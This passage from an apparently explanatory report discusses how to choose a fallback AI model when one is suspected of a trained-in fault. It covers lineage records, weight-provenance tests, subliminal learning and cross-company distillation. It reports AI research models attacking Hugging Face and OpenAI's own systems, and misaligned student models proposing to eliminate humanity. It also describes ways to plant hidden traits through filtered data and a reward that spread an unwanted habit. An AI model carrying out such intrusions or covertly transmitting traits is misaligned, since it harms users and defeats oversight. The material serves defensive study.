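*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Astra probably shares the fault. OpenAI released Sol and Astra less than two months apart, so it plausibly trained them in similar ways, which would tend to produce similar misbehaviour. The post also speculates that Astra and the main research model may come from the same base model, in which case the research model's conduct would be some evidence against Astra. Its author could not find out whether any model from Astra's family had been involved. OpenAI's report had described one that was involved in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, but not in the Hugging Face attack.

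The release dates are weak evidence, because a developer can change a lot between two models released close together. According to the OpenAI system card, the changes that improved Astra's alignment range from the mix of its pretraining data to the grading in its reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This supports OpenAI's view that training can make related models behave differently, but about half the flags remained, and the comparison was with Sol, not the model that acted on July 19.

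OpenAI's argument shows that Astra did not necessarily have the fault, but it would not qualify Astra as a fallback if the July 19 model were the suspect. "Same family, different post-training" doesn't show that the probability of a shared fault is below any particular limit, such as the 0.175 in the earlier invented case. To show that, OpenAI would have to list the tasks, graders and training data the two models shared, show that the probable causes were not among them, and test Astra for the particular behaviour.

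Outsiders can't work out for themselves which models are related to the suspect model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as first describing the main attacker as an "even more capable" model that it had not yet released. Gizmodo's *OpenAI smuggled the announcement of Astra, its next AI model* notes that OpenAI later described it as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. Gizmodo also asked how one of the company's models was related to another that it had described only vaguely, and got no reply.

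### Training records

The developer's records are the best evidence of lineage. With complete records, an engineer could enter a suspect model's name and get a list of its relatives, sorted by what they share. The search would take minutes, and the company could run it as a drill.

Complete records are hard to keep. Researchers copy checkpoints to try things out, and the copies may have names that only they understand. OpenAI's late discovery of July 29 would make sense if a copy or side branch was missing from the main inventory. The developer also has no record of what outsiders do. A customer who trains a small model on a model's answers has made a derivative that the developer may never hear about.

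The message board may have linked models in a less obvious way. During training in May and June, agents read notes that other agents had written, then gained or lost reward for what they did next. If agents from more than one of the research models used the board, one model's writing became part of another model's training environment. This link would not appear in any list of datasets, because nobody had chosen the notes as training data. To find it, investigators would have to check which runs had access to the same services at the same time.

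A research model can also influence a product through ordinary training data. This is important when choosing a fallback, because a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from its outputs. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the main research model would eventually have helped to train commercial models, for instance by generating data for them, because the question was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of models that serve as teachers for distillation, even if it never releases them, and to filter synthetic data more strictly.

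### Tests for shared weights

Investigators who don't trust the records can check the models themselves for signs of a common origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents a way to tell whether two models began from separate random weights or share an origin. A fine-tuned copy keeps much of the pattern of its original weights, even when its answers have changed.

To decide whether two models are suspiciously similar, investigators need to know how similar they would be by chance. The test gets this by making artificial copies of one model. A language model contains many internal units whose order doesn't matter, so a program can shuffle them, along with their connections, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers. If the two original models began separately, the unshuffled version should match the other model no better than the shuffled copies do.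 If they have a common origin, their units will still line up, and the unshuffled version will match much better. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were in fact independent:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

With 99 shuffled copies, none of which matches as well as the original, p is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01.

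Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. Their tests still worked after one of the models had been fine-tuned extensively. These tests rely on assumptions about how the models are built and trained, so the researchers also devised another that compares the models' internal activity. It works on models with different designs and can identify which parts of two models are related. It also still works when someone has altered the weights to hide their origin.

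In an emergency, a developer could run such a test between the suspect model and every checkpoint in its storage. This might have turned up the forgotten checkpoint sooner, if the search could reach it. In the invented family, the test should link Model 2 to the week-6 checkpoint, Model 2 Legal and Model 2 Code. It would not link Model 2 to Model 2 Mini, which began from new random weights, or to Model 3. Zhu and colleagues designed their p-values to be valid whatever data the models trained on. This helps settle who copied whose weights, but it also means that two models trained on the same poisoned data can appear independent.

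A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because it shows that two models have a common origin but not whether they separated before the fault entered. Model 2 Code would test positive even if the fault entered in a training run that did not contribute to it. The test requires the weights of both models, which developers of commercial models rarely share.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether one company's model descends from another's without access to the possible descendant's weights. The test uses the order of the first model's training examples. Models tend to memorize recent examples better than early ones, and a copy inherits this pattern. If the second model has memorized the first model's late examples better than its early ones, it probably descends from the first, because a separately trained model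 would not be expected to show a pattern that matches that order.

The first developer needs its own training data to run this test, and most developers are reluctant to disclose theirs. A developer could still run it privately to look for unauthorised copies of a suspect model. The tests also require either a large amount of text from the second model or the retraining of several models for comparison, so they would be more useful for drawing up a list of relatives in advance than for finding them in the first hours of an emergency.

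### Public disclosure

Customers choosing a fallback usually have neither records nor weights, so they depend on what the developer publishes. The training section of the OpenAI system card for Astra says that the company used diverse datasets and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't name a base model, a teacher or any model that wrote training data. Only the later section on malicious prompts mentions that OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which makes GPT-Red part of Astra's lineage.

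The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. In the section on synthetic data, developers report whether they trained the model on AI-generated data and which models generated it. Developers who have modified an existing commercial model must also name that model. If developers filled in the template honestly, their summaries would link Model 2 Mini and Model 2 Legal to Model 2.

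The template would be less useful for identifying the other relatives. It covers training content, so a summary might omit a shared set of practice environments or a model that only graded answers. Model 3 could then look unrelated to Model 2. A summary also doesn't list a model's checkpoints or show which of a company's products share an unreleased base model.

The duty also applies only to models that a developer puts on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the July attack, so that model would have had no summary of its own. A European customer could have learned of it only if OpenAI had used it to generate training data for a product and named it in that product's summary.

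## How a student model inherits traits from its teacher

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Suppose the developer of the invented family read every answer that Model 2 Mini learned from and removed anything objectionable. Model 2 Mini might still have Model 2's fault. Because checking a fallback's training data can't rule out the suspect model's fault, it matters more which models wrote that data.

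### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. According to Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*, the team was studying a chatbot that had learned to write flawed code and begun to behave like an internet troll. When the researchers asked it for random numbers, it kept producing 666 and 420. They removed the numbers with bad associations and fine-tuned a second model on the rest, and it started to misbehave too. The team released a preprint in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026.

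The best-known version of the experiment uses a harmless trait, a love of owls or some other animal. When van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it, they followed these steps:

1. They made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) saying that it loved a certain animal. Cloud and colleagues also made some teachers by fine-tuning.
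2. The teacher continued 30,000 short sequences of numbers.
3. A program discarded every reply that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on those 10,000 replies.
5. They trained a control student in the same way, on numbers from a model without the special prompt.
6. They asked both students neutral questions about their favourite animal.

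The control is necessary because training on any numbers can change how a model answers. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for control students, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students trained on code the teacher wrote also picked up its preferences.

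Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes answers from a student trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered numbers. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity. It gave the advice in the headline to a user who was fed up with their husband. Misalignment also passed through written reasoning, even though an AI judge had first removed reasoning that might encourage misalignment, according to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on LessWrong.

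These experiments show that hidden transfer can happen, but they were set up to produce it. The researchers prompted the teacher to think about its animal all the time, and the traits were simple. Anna Sztyber-Betley, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, calls the effect weak and says that not every paragraph of AI-written text carries a hidden message.

### Why imitation pulls the student toward the teacher

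Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the result. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*: one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. This holds only if both models started from the same weights.

A simplified version takes a few lines. Let T be the teacher's change, the difference between its weights and the shared starting weights. Suppose that a model's output is a single number and that g lists how much this output rises per unit increase in each weight. If T is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by g·T. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) Training shifts the student's weights to close that gap, by

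S = η (g·T) g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moved the same way as the teacher, multiply the two changes:

S·T = η (g·T)²

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change. Their dot product is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the output the student is copying.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the first controls how readily it names owls. The teacher's change is T = (3, 1). The output on number sequences depends on both weights, with gradient g = (1, 2), so the gap between teacher and student is 3 + 2 = 5. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student's step is S = 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). This step is at 45 degrees to the teacher's change, with S·T = 2.5. The student was trained only on number sequences, but its first weight rose by 0.5, so it now names owls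 more readily.

The theorem does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. If g were (−1, 4), the gap would be 1 and the student's step would be (−0.1, 0.4). S·T would still be positive, at 0.1, but the first weight would have fallen, so the student would name owls less often. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, students trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did.

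The guarantee also fails if the student started from different weights, because its output then depends on its weights in a different way. If its sensitivities are (−2, 1) instead of (1, 2), the same gap of 5 produces a step of (−1, 0.5). The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is −2.5, so the student has moved away from the teacher's change while learning to copy the teacher's numbers.

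Real training also differs from the theorem. It takes thousands of steps, the student usually learns from sampled text rather than the teacher's exact outputs, and a filter has removed some of that text. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl teacher, because its trait came from a system prompt and its weights never changed, so T is zero.

### The steering vector

"We don't know exactly how it works," Cloud said in IBM Think's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation since then, which covers teachers that get their trait from a prompt.

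As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its activations. One vector might make the model more cheerful and another might make it talk about cats. Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to apply a similar vector to itself. They measured both:

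v_teacher = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

v_student = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before it

During training, the student's shift aligned more and more closely with v_teacher. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little alignment, about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

To test whether the vector causes the transfer, the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, leaving the prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When the researchers removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the trait. When they reset a trained student's activations along v_student to their original values, more than half of its trait-related behaviour disappeared.

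The explanation also predicts which traits a student will inherit. Blank and colleagues made a vector for each of 16 animals and added it to the original model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's favourite animal, and no student inherited a preference for any of those four animals.

A vector for loving cats changes a model's output about cats, but it also has accidental side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. The filter removes all the text about cats but leaves the side effects. The student learns the vector to reproduce these side effects, so it also acquires the love of cats. In a different model, the vector for loving cats would have different side effects, so training that model on the same numbers should do little to make it love cats. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that adding trait vectors to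 one model, OLMo, made it worse at predicting numbers generated by a different model, Qwen, with the same traits.

This is good evidence for simple preferences, but even for those, a single vector did not account for the whole effect. The researchers mostly used prompted teachers, though they found much the same with a fine-tuned one. A fault that a model picks up over months of reinforcement learning, such as breaking rules when its tools fail, may not correspond to one direction in its activations. If it doesn't, their results suggest that it would be less likely to pass to a student through unrelated data.

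They also found that students acquired traits only when trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Students did not acquire traits when training adjusted all their weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the whole effect depends on LoRA. That would be reassuring about students such as Model 2 Mini, which was trained from random weights and so had all its weights adjusted.

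But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer while adjusting every weight of a small model, Pythia-160M, with stochastic gradient descent, the plainest training method available. Blank and colleagues had found that this method didn't produce transfer even with LoRA. Part of the difference may be the learning rate (the size of each training step), which had to be much higher than usual. This one clear success shows that the effect doesn't require LoRA, so a developer shouldn't treat full training as protection.

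### Strong in some models, absent in others

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect but found that its strength varied widely. It was strong in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Political preferences passed more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for its control. When the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, the effect was weaker but still present.

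*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects. It tracked the probability that a student would begin its answer with the teacher's favorite animal, averaged over the whole of training. Across five models, training on the teacher's numbers raised this probability by 3 percentage points on average. The rise was 9.1 points for the largest Qwen model, 0.8 for Llama 3 8B, and zero for the smallest Qwen model. The probability could jump during training and fall back later, so a test of the finished student might miss a trait that an earlier checkpoint had.

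Resistance to subliminal learning may depend on the training method, so using a resistant model such as Ministral for all students may not stop them from inheriting a teacher's traits. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took models that had shown no subliminal learning under the usual method and trained only the weights that represent the input words. Some of those models then acquired the teacher's trait, so the data had contained information that the usual method failed to pick up.

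A student can inherit skills in the same way as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model that had become good at counting letters in words. A student with the same base model, trained on the teacher's answers to other prompts, counted letters with up to 59.8 percent accuracy. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers to the same prompts reached 26.6 percent. This complicates the capability criterion, because a student could gain a dangerous ability that nobody meant to teach it and that nothing in its training data would suggest. Assessors should therefore repeat their capability tests on any fallback trained on the outputs of a stronger related model.

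### Students with a different base model

In the first experiments, the trait hardly ever passed between unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 student but not a Qwen2.5 student, according to VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning*. Cloud told the outlet that developers could avoid the problem by choosing a teacher and student from different families, or different base models within the same family. If this always worked, using a different base model would be enough to rule out hidden traits inherited from the teacher, although the student could still copy visible faults in its data.

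Experiments in 2026 showed that a student model can inherit traits from a teacher in a different model family through ordinary text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported this in *Phantom Transfer*, having already described the effect in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*. They told a Gemma model to answer everyday questions with a hidden fondness for something, such as Catholicism, New York City or Joseph Stalin. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to it, using keyword lists and an AI judge that was told what to look for. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, about as strongly as Gemma students did.

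Students sometimes learned a slightly different preference from the intended one. Some that were meant to love Stalin preferred Lenin, and after stricter filtering the Catholic data produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. These near misses suggest that the students picked up faint associations in the meaning of the text. For example, the New York answers repeatedly recommended public transport.

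Commenters on the post argued that this should not count as subliminal learning. One commenter distinguished two kinds of link between data and trait. Some links exist in the world, such as the association of tweed with Britain, and any model that knows about the world can pick them up. Others are accidents of one model's weights, and only a closely related model can pick them up. On this view, the first kind is also easier to detect, because a sufficiently good reader could find it. When a commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of each dataset and the text of the post with the answers blacked out, it identified the hidden subject for some of the five datasets but missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. The post describes an earlier test in which Claude was given three of the datasets with only a warning about possible poisoning and got one right.

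The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of link can be hard to tell apart even in numbers. Sztyber-Betley noticed that the owl-loving model often wrote 121, the number of the snowy owl plate in the book *Birds of America*. The eagle-loving model wrote 747, the number of a Boeing aeroplane. Any model trained on text about the book or the aeroplane could in principle make the same connection.

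A developer can also create hidden effects without any model writing a word. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with ordinary preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They used a model to score each answer r to a prompt p by how much more likely a system prompt s would make it:

score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

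Researchers used a model to score pairs of answers, subtracted the worse answer's score from the better one's, and kept the examples with the highest results. When a system prompt told the scoring model to reply in Spanish, the selected examples contained no Spanish, but students trained on them replied in Spanish. Other selections gave students a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The same selection worked on models with different architectures (internal designs).

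The student inherits the trait because many tiny pushes add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each selected example pushes the student 0.03 units toward Spanish on average, with random variation of about 1 unit. After 100 examples, the total push is 3, less than the random variation of about 10. After 10,000 examples, the push is 300 and the variation is only about 100, because random pushes partly cancel. Reading the examples one by one would not reveal the trait, because no single example looks suspicious.

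If a suspect model chose which human-written examples to keep in the fallback's training data, it graded that data and therefore belongs to the fallback's lineage, even if it wrote none of the examples.

### Numbers across models

Hidden traits can also pass between different models through numbers, though usually much less strongly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same one million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting skill did not pass to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5 percent against 9.3 for its control. Direct training could raise Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 percent.

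Tang and colleagues did the most systematic comparison. They used families of small models whose makers had varied one thing at a time: the random weights before pretraining, the order of the pretraining data, or the data itself. For each type of teacher-student pair, they ran many experiments with different settings and counted how often a student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

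| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same random weights, different pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different random weights, same pretraining data | 48% | 3.4 |
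| OLMo: different random weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A student would rarely beat every control by luck, so even the 14 percent in the last row is far more than chance would produce. The typical gain was small when the models differed, but there were exceptions, such as a Pythia student that gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different random weights and a different data order.

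In the OLMo models, sharing pretraining data helped traits transfer at least as much as sharing the initial random weights did. A test for whether two models started from the same weights would therefore miss some of the similarities that let a trait pass from one to the other.

The experiments are a limited guide to commercial models. Most of them used models with 160 million weights and no post-training, and the traits were mainly preferences for animals. Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

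### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. These probabilities give the student much more information than a finished sentence does, because they also show how likely the teacher was to choose each alternative.

Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears and then distilled them in this way, using text screened to exclude bears and related words. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, it picked up more of the preference from the unrelated teacher than from a teacher made from its own base model. In a separate comparison of small models, pairs with the same base model did not consistently show more transfer. For this kind of training, using a different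 base model may offer little protection against inheriting the teacher's traits.

Much of this transfer happened because the teacher gave the word "bear" an unusually high probability, and this probability was available to the student even though the text didn't mention bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, transfer fell sharply. Transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost vanished. A developer that knew the trait could exclude the relevant words in the same way, but in an emergency the developer may not know which words to exclude.

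A base model might also pass on a preference easily but be slow to acquire one. Pythia-160M, for example, affected every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. So if a developer trains a copy of the suspect model on the suspect's outputs and finds no transfer, another student could still have learned the fault.

### Finding a hidden trait

Checking the data directly works badly. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish an animal-loving teacher's numbers from those of a neutral model. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect sorting scores 1.

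Hu and colleagues had more success with SALVE, a method that keeps a model's weights fixed and searches for a system prompt that makes the training data as probable as possible. It first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put this into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the resulting prompt named the teacher's animal. The best of eight existing methods identified the animal in 7 runs, and the others never did.

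SALVE also recovered traits from data that had not changed the student, so an investigator could use it to screen a fallback's training data for traits that no one has yet seen in the fallback's behaviour. It was less reliable when the teacher got its trait from a steering vector instead of a prompt. A fault from a real training run might be even harder to recover, especially if no short prompt describes it.

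Other researchers look for the trait in the student's weights. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, starts with several datasets on different subjects from the same teacher. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on each and compares the changes in the weights. A trait should push the weights in much the same way every time, while skills such as coding or arithmetic should vary with the subject. The method measures the inconsistency of each direction of change v as

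ρ(v) = variance of the change along v ÷ (average change along v)²

In an invented example, three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 1, 5 and 9 in another. The second direction has a larger average change, but its inconsistency is about 0.43, compared with 0.007 for the first, so the first is the better candidate for a hidden trait. Investigators can exaggerate that change in the model and see what it starts talking about. In Egan and colleagues' tests, exaggerating the change revealed the teacher's preferred animal without any hint of what to look for, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability.

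STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone still has to interpret it. It also needs either a teacher that can generate varied datasets or several datasets the teacher generated earlier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs only one trained model's weights, and it identified the trait of nearly every student tested. The paper also showed that a preference a student learned from numbers could change the pictures made by an image generator that used the student to process its text. Text-only tests of such a product would miss some effects of an inherited trait.

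### Preventing the transfer

Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to keep the trait out during training. Their method adds a penalty for moving too far from the base model:

loss = imitation loss + λ × distance from the base model

The penalty depends on how far the student's probabilities for the next word have moved from the base model's. Its weight, λ, stays high for the first third of training and then falls gradually to zero, so the student can still learn the task. With the penalty, the average gain in trait probability fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 when students learned from numbers, and from 3.32 to 0.85 when they learned from the teacher's worked solutions to maths problems. Accuracy on the maths problems rose by 22.2 points, almost as much as the 23.0 points without the penalty.

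Some models did worse than the averages suggest. Gemma still gained 4.14 points of the unwanted preference from the worked solutions, and Llama lost 7.3 points of the improvement in maths. The alternatives were less reliable. Rephrasing the prompts in the training data often left the trait in place, and freezing some of the student's layers only partly reduced it and made the student worse at maths.

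Such a penalty can't clear a fallback that has already finished training. It also doesn't suit a student that starts from random weights, because there is no useful base model to stay close to. If the base model already has the fault, the penalty helps preserve it.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why an unwanted habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures spread through the company's products, though nobody had tried to plant it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit was worse in GPT-5.4, and investigators found it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These users received 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

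The models' habit of mentioning creatures came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used a reward signal to make the Nerdy personality playful, and it turned out to favour answers with creatures in them. The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that setting. Some of the models' answers then became training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

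GPT-5.5 probably inherited this trait at least partly through its training data. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly. The company did not separate the two routes. Anyone searching the data for "goblin" could have found the examples, so this was not subliminal learning. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

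Even so, a habit that was easy to see and filter reached the next model, because OpenAI started training that model before understanding the problem. GPT-5.4 would have been a poor fallback for avoiding the goblin habit. OpenAI plans to filter synthetic data more strictly, which should help with the next visible habit but could miss a hidden one.

### Judging a student as a fallback

Under the lineage criterion, a student of the suspect model therefore remains suspect even if its training dataset is clean. Cloud and colleagues similarly wrote in *Nature* that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour.

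The risk of hidden transfer is greatest for a student that shares the suspect model's base model and has trained on its outputs. If Model 2 Code had learned from Model 2's solutions to programming problems, it could have inherited a fault from Model 2's post-training even if its own post-training was sound. A developer should leave such a student off the list of fallbacks until it has passed tests for that fault.

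Model 2 Mini has a different base model, which lowers the risk by an amount that depends on its training data. Numbers or narrow technical data would transfer little of Model 2's traits, judging by the Llama student, which chose cats only a few percent of the time. But Model 2 Mini presumably trained on Model 2's answers to many kinds of questions, which is closer to the conditions under which Draganov and colleagues saw no large difference between related and unrelated students. If the developer used on-policy distillation, the different base model may lower the risk even less.

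These percentages measure how strongly students acquired chosen preferences, in experiments that mostly used small models. They are not the probability of a shared fault used in the earlier formula. Even a small effect can still be unsafe. If a student acquired a harmful habit that appeared in 2 percent of its tasks, and it handled 1,000 tasks a day as a fallback, it would misbehave about 20 times a day.

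A developer could get better evidence by repeating the owl experiment with its own models. It would train one copy of the fallback's base model on a sample of the suspect model's outputs and another on similar outputs from a model without the fault, then test both for the fault. If only the first copy showed the fault, the fallback should stay off. If neither did, the fallback would look somewhat safer, but its full training run used far more data than the sample, so signals too faint to affect the copies could have added up in the fallback.

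## Whether models from different developers fail independently

A customer whose model has to stop could avoid most of these relationships between models by switching to another company's model. If the two companies don't share weights or training data with each other, their models should make different mistakes, so a fault in one should be little reason to suspect the other.

Another company's model may have inherited the suspect model's fault by training on text that the suspect model or a closely related model generated. Similar training may also have produced the same fault without any contact between the companies. Good records can rule out inheritance but not this second possibility, because if reinforcement learning tends to teach a bad habit wherever developers use it, the habit will appear in models whose records have nothing in common.

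### Distillation between companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to TechInformed, all three companies ranked in the top 15 on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so a customer leaving Claude might well have considered them. None had replied publicly when TechInformed published its report.

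In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that 151 million training queries had been attributed to Alibaba by September. That month the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused those four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, summarised in Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026), dates the start of the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models as targets.

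Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that the U.S. officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over what counts as standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says leading developers routinely distil their own models.

When choosing a fallback, it matters whether the distillation happened and how much it shaped the student model, not whether it was legal. There is little evidence about how much it shaped the student. Anthropic can see what an account asked, but not what a company did with the answers, and it competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

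Still, the quantities are large enough to matter. Olmo 3 Think, an American model with published training data, learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples. If the three companies had split the 16 million exchanges equally, each would have had more than twice as many. The comparison is rough, because one exchange may be a single step in a longer task.

Z.ai made GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to in July. The accusation is against the company and doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 itself learned from an American model. But anyone who wanted it as a fallback for a GPT model with a fault learned in training would have to ask whether GLM-5.2 had learned from a GPT model and might share the fault.

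Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible, since a company that copies a model's answers to gain its abilities has little reason to copy its refusals. A customer who switched away from a suspect model could therefore end up with one that has the same dangerous abilities, and perhaps the same fault, but not the safeguards.

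Some developers may have avoided distilling rivals' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance barred its researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result. Such a policy would make a company's models better candidates for an independent fallback, if outsiders could verify that its staff had followed it.

Even that policy would not keep all text written by rivals' models out of a developer's training data. People post chatbot answers on forums, publish AI-written articles and share AI-written code, and web crawlers collect this text for pretraining. Most of it is unlabeled, so a developer can't simply exclude the text that a suspect model wrote.

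### The teachers of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a U.S. non-profit that publishes its models' training data and methods as well as their weights. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), therefore gives an unusually full account of which outside models helped to make it. The main ones were:

| Stage of training | Outside models | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Google's Gemma 3 | Flagged scientific papers containing personal information |
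| Midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected text | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3; OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Rewrote maths pages and wrote quiz questions and reasoning |
| Learning to reason from examples | Alibaba's QwQ-32B; DeepSeek's R1 | Wrote the reasoning and answers |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Qwen3, in a large and a small version | Wrote the better answers (large) and the worse ones (small) |
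| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B | Scored answers to chat prompts |
| Learning to use tools | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 | Produced example sessions |

About 57.5 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens come from datasets that Ai2 labels synthetic. Models wrote somewhat less than that, because one of these datasets, Flan, mostly recasts older datasets as instructions. The synthetic text is only about 1 percent of the roughly 6 trillion total training tokens, but it comes late, and *Olmo 3* cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

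Olmo 3 has its own base model, but it was trained partly on the output of models from at least three other developers. If GPT-4.1 were the suspect model, an assessor would be wrong to list Olmo 3 as unrelated just because a different organisation made it. The risk of a shared fault might still be small, since GPT-4.1 was one of many models that generated the training data, and its share mostly covered maths, code and tools.

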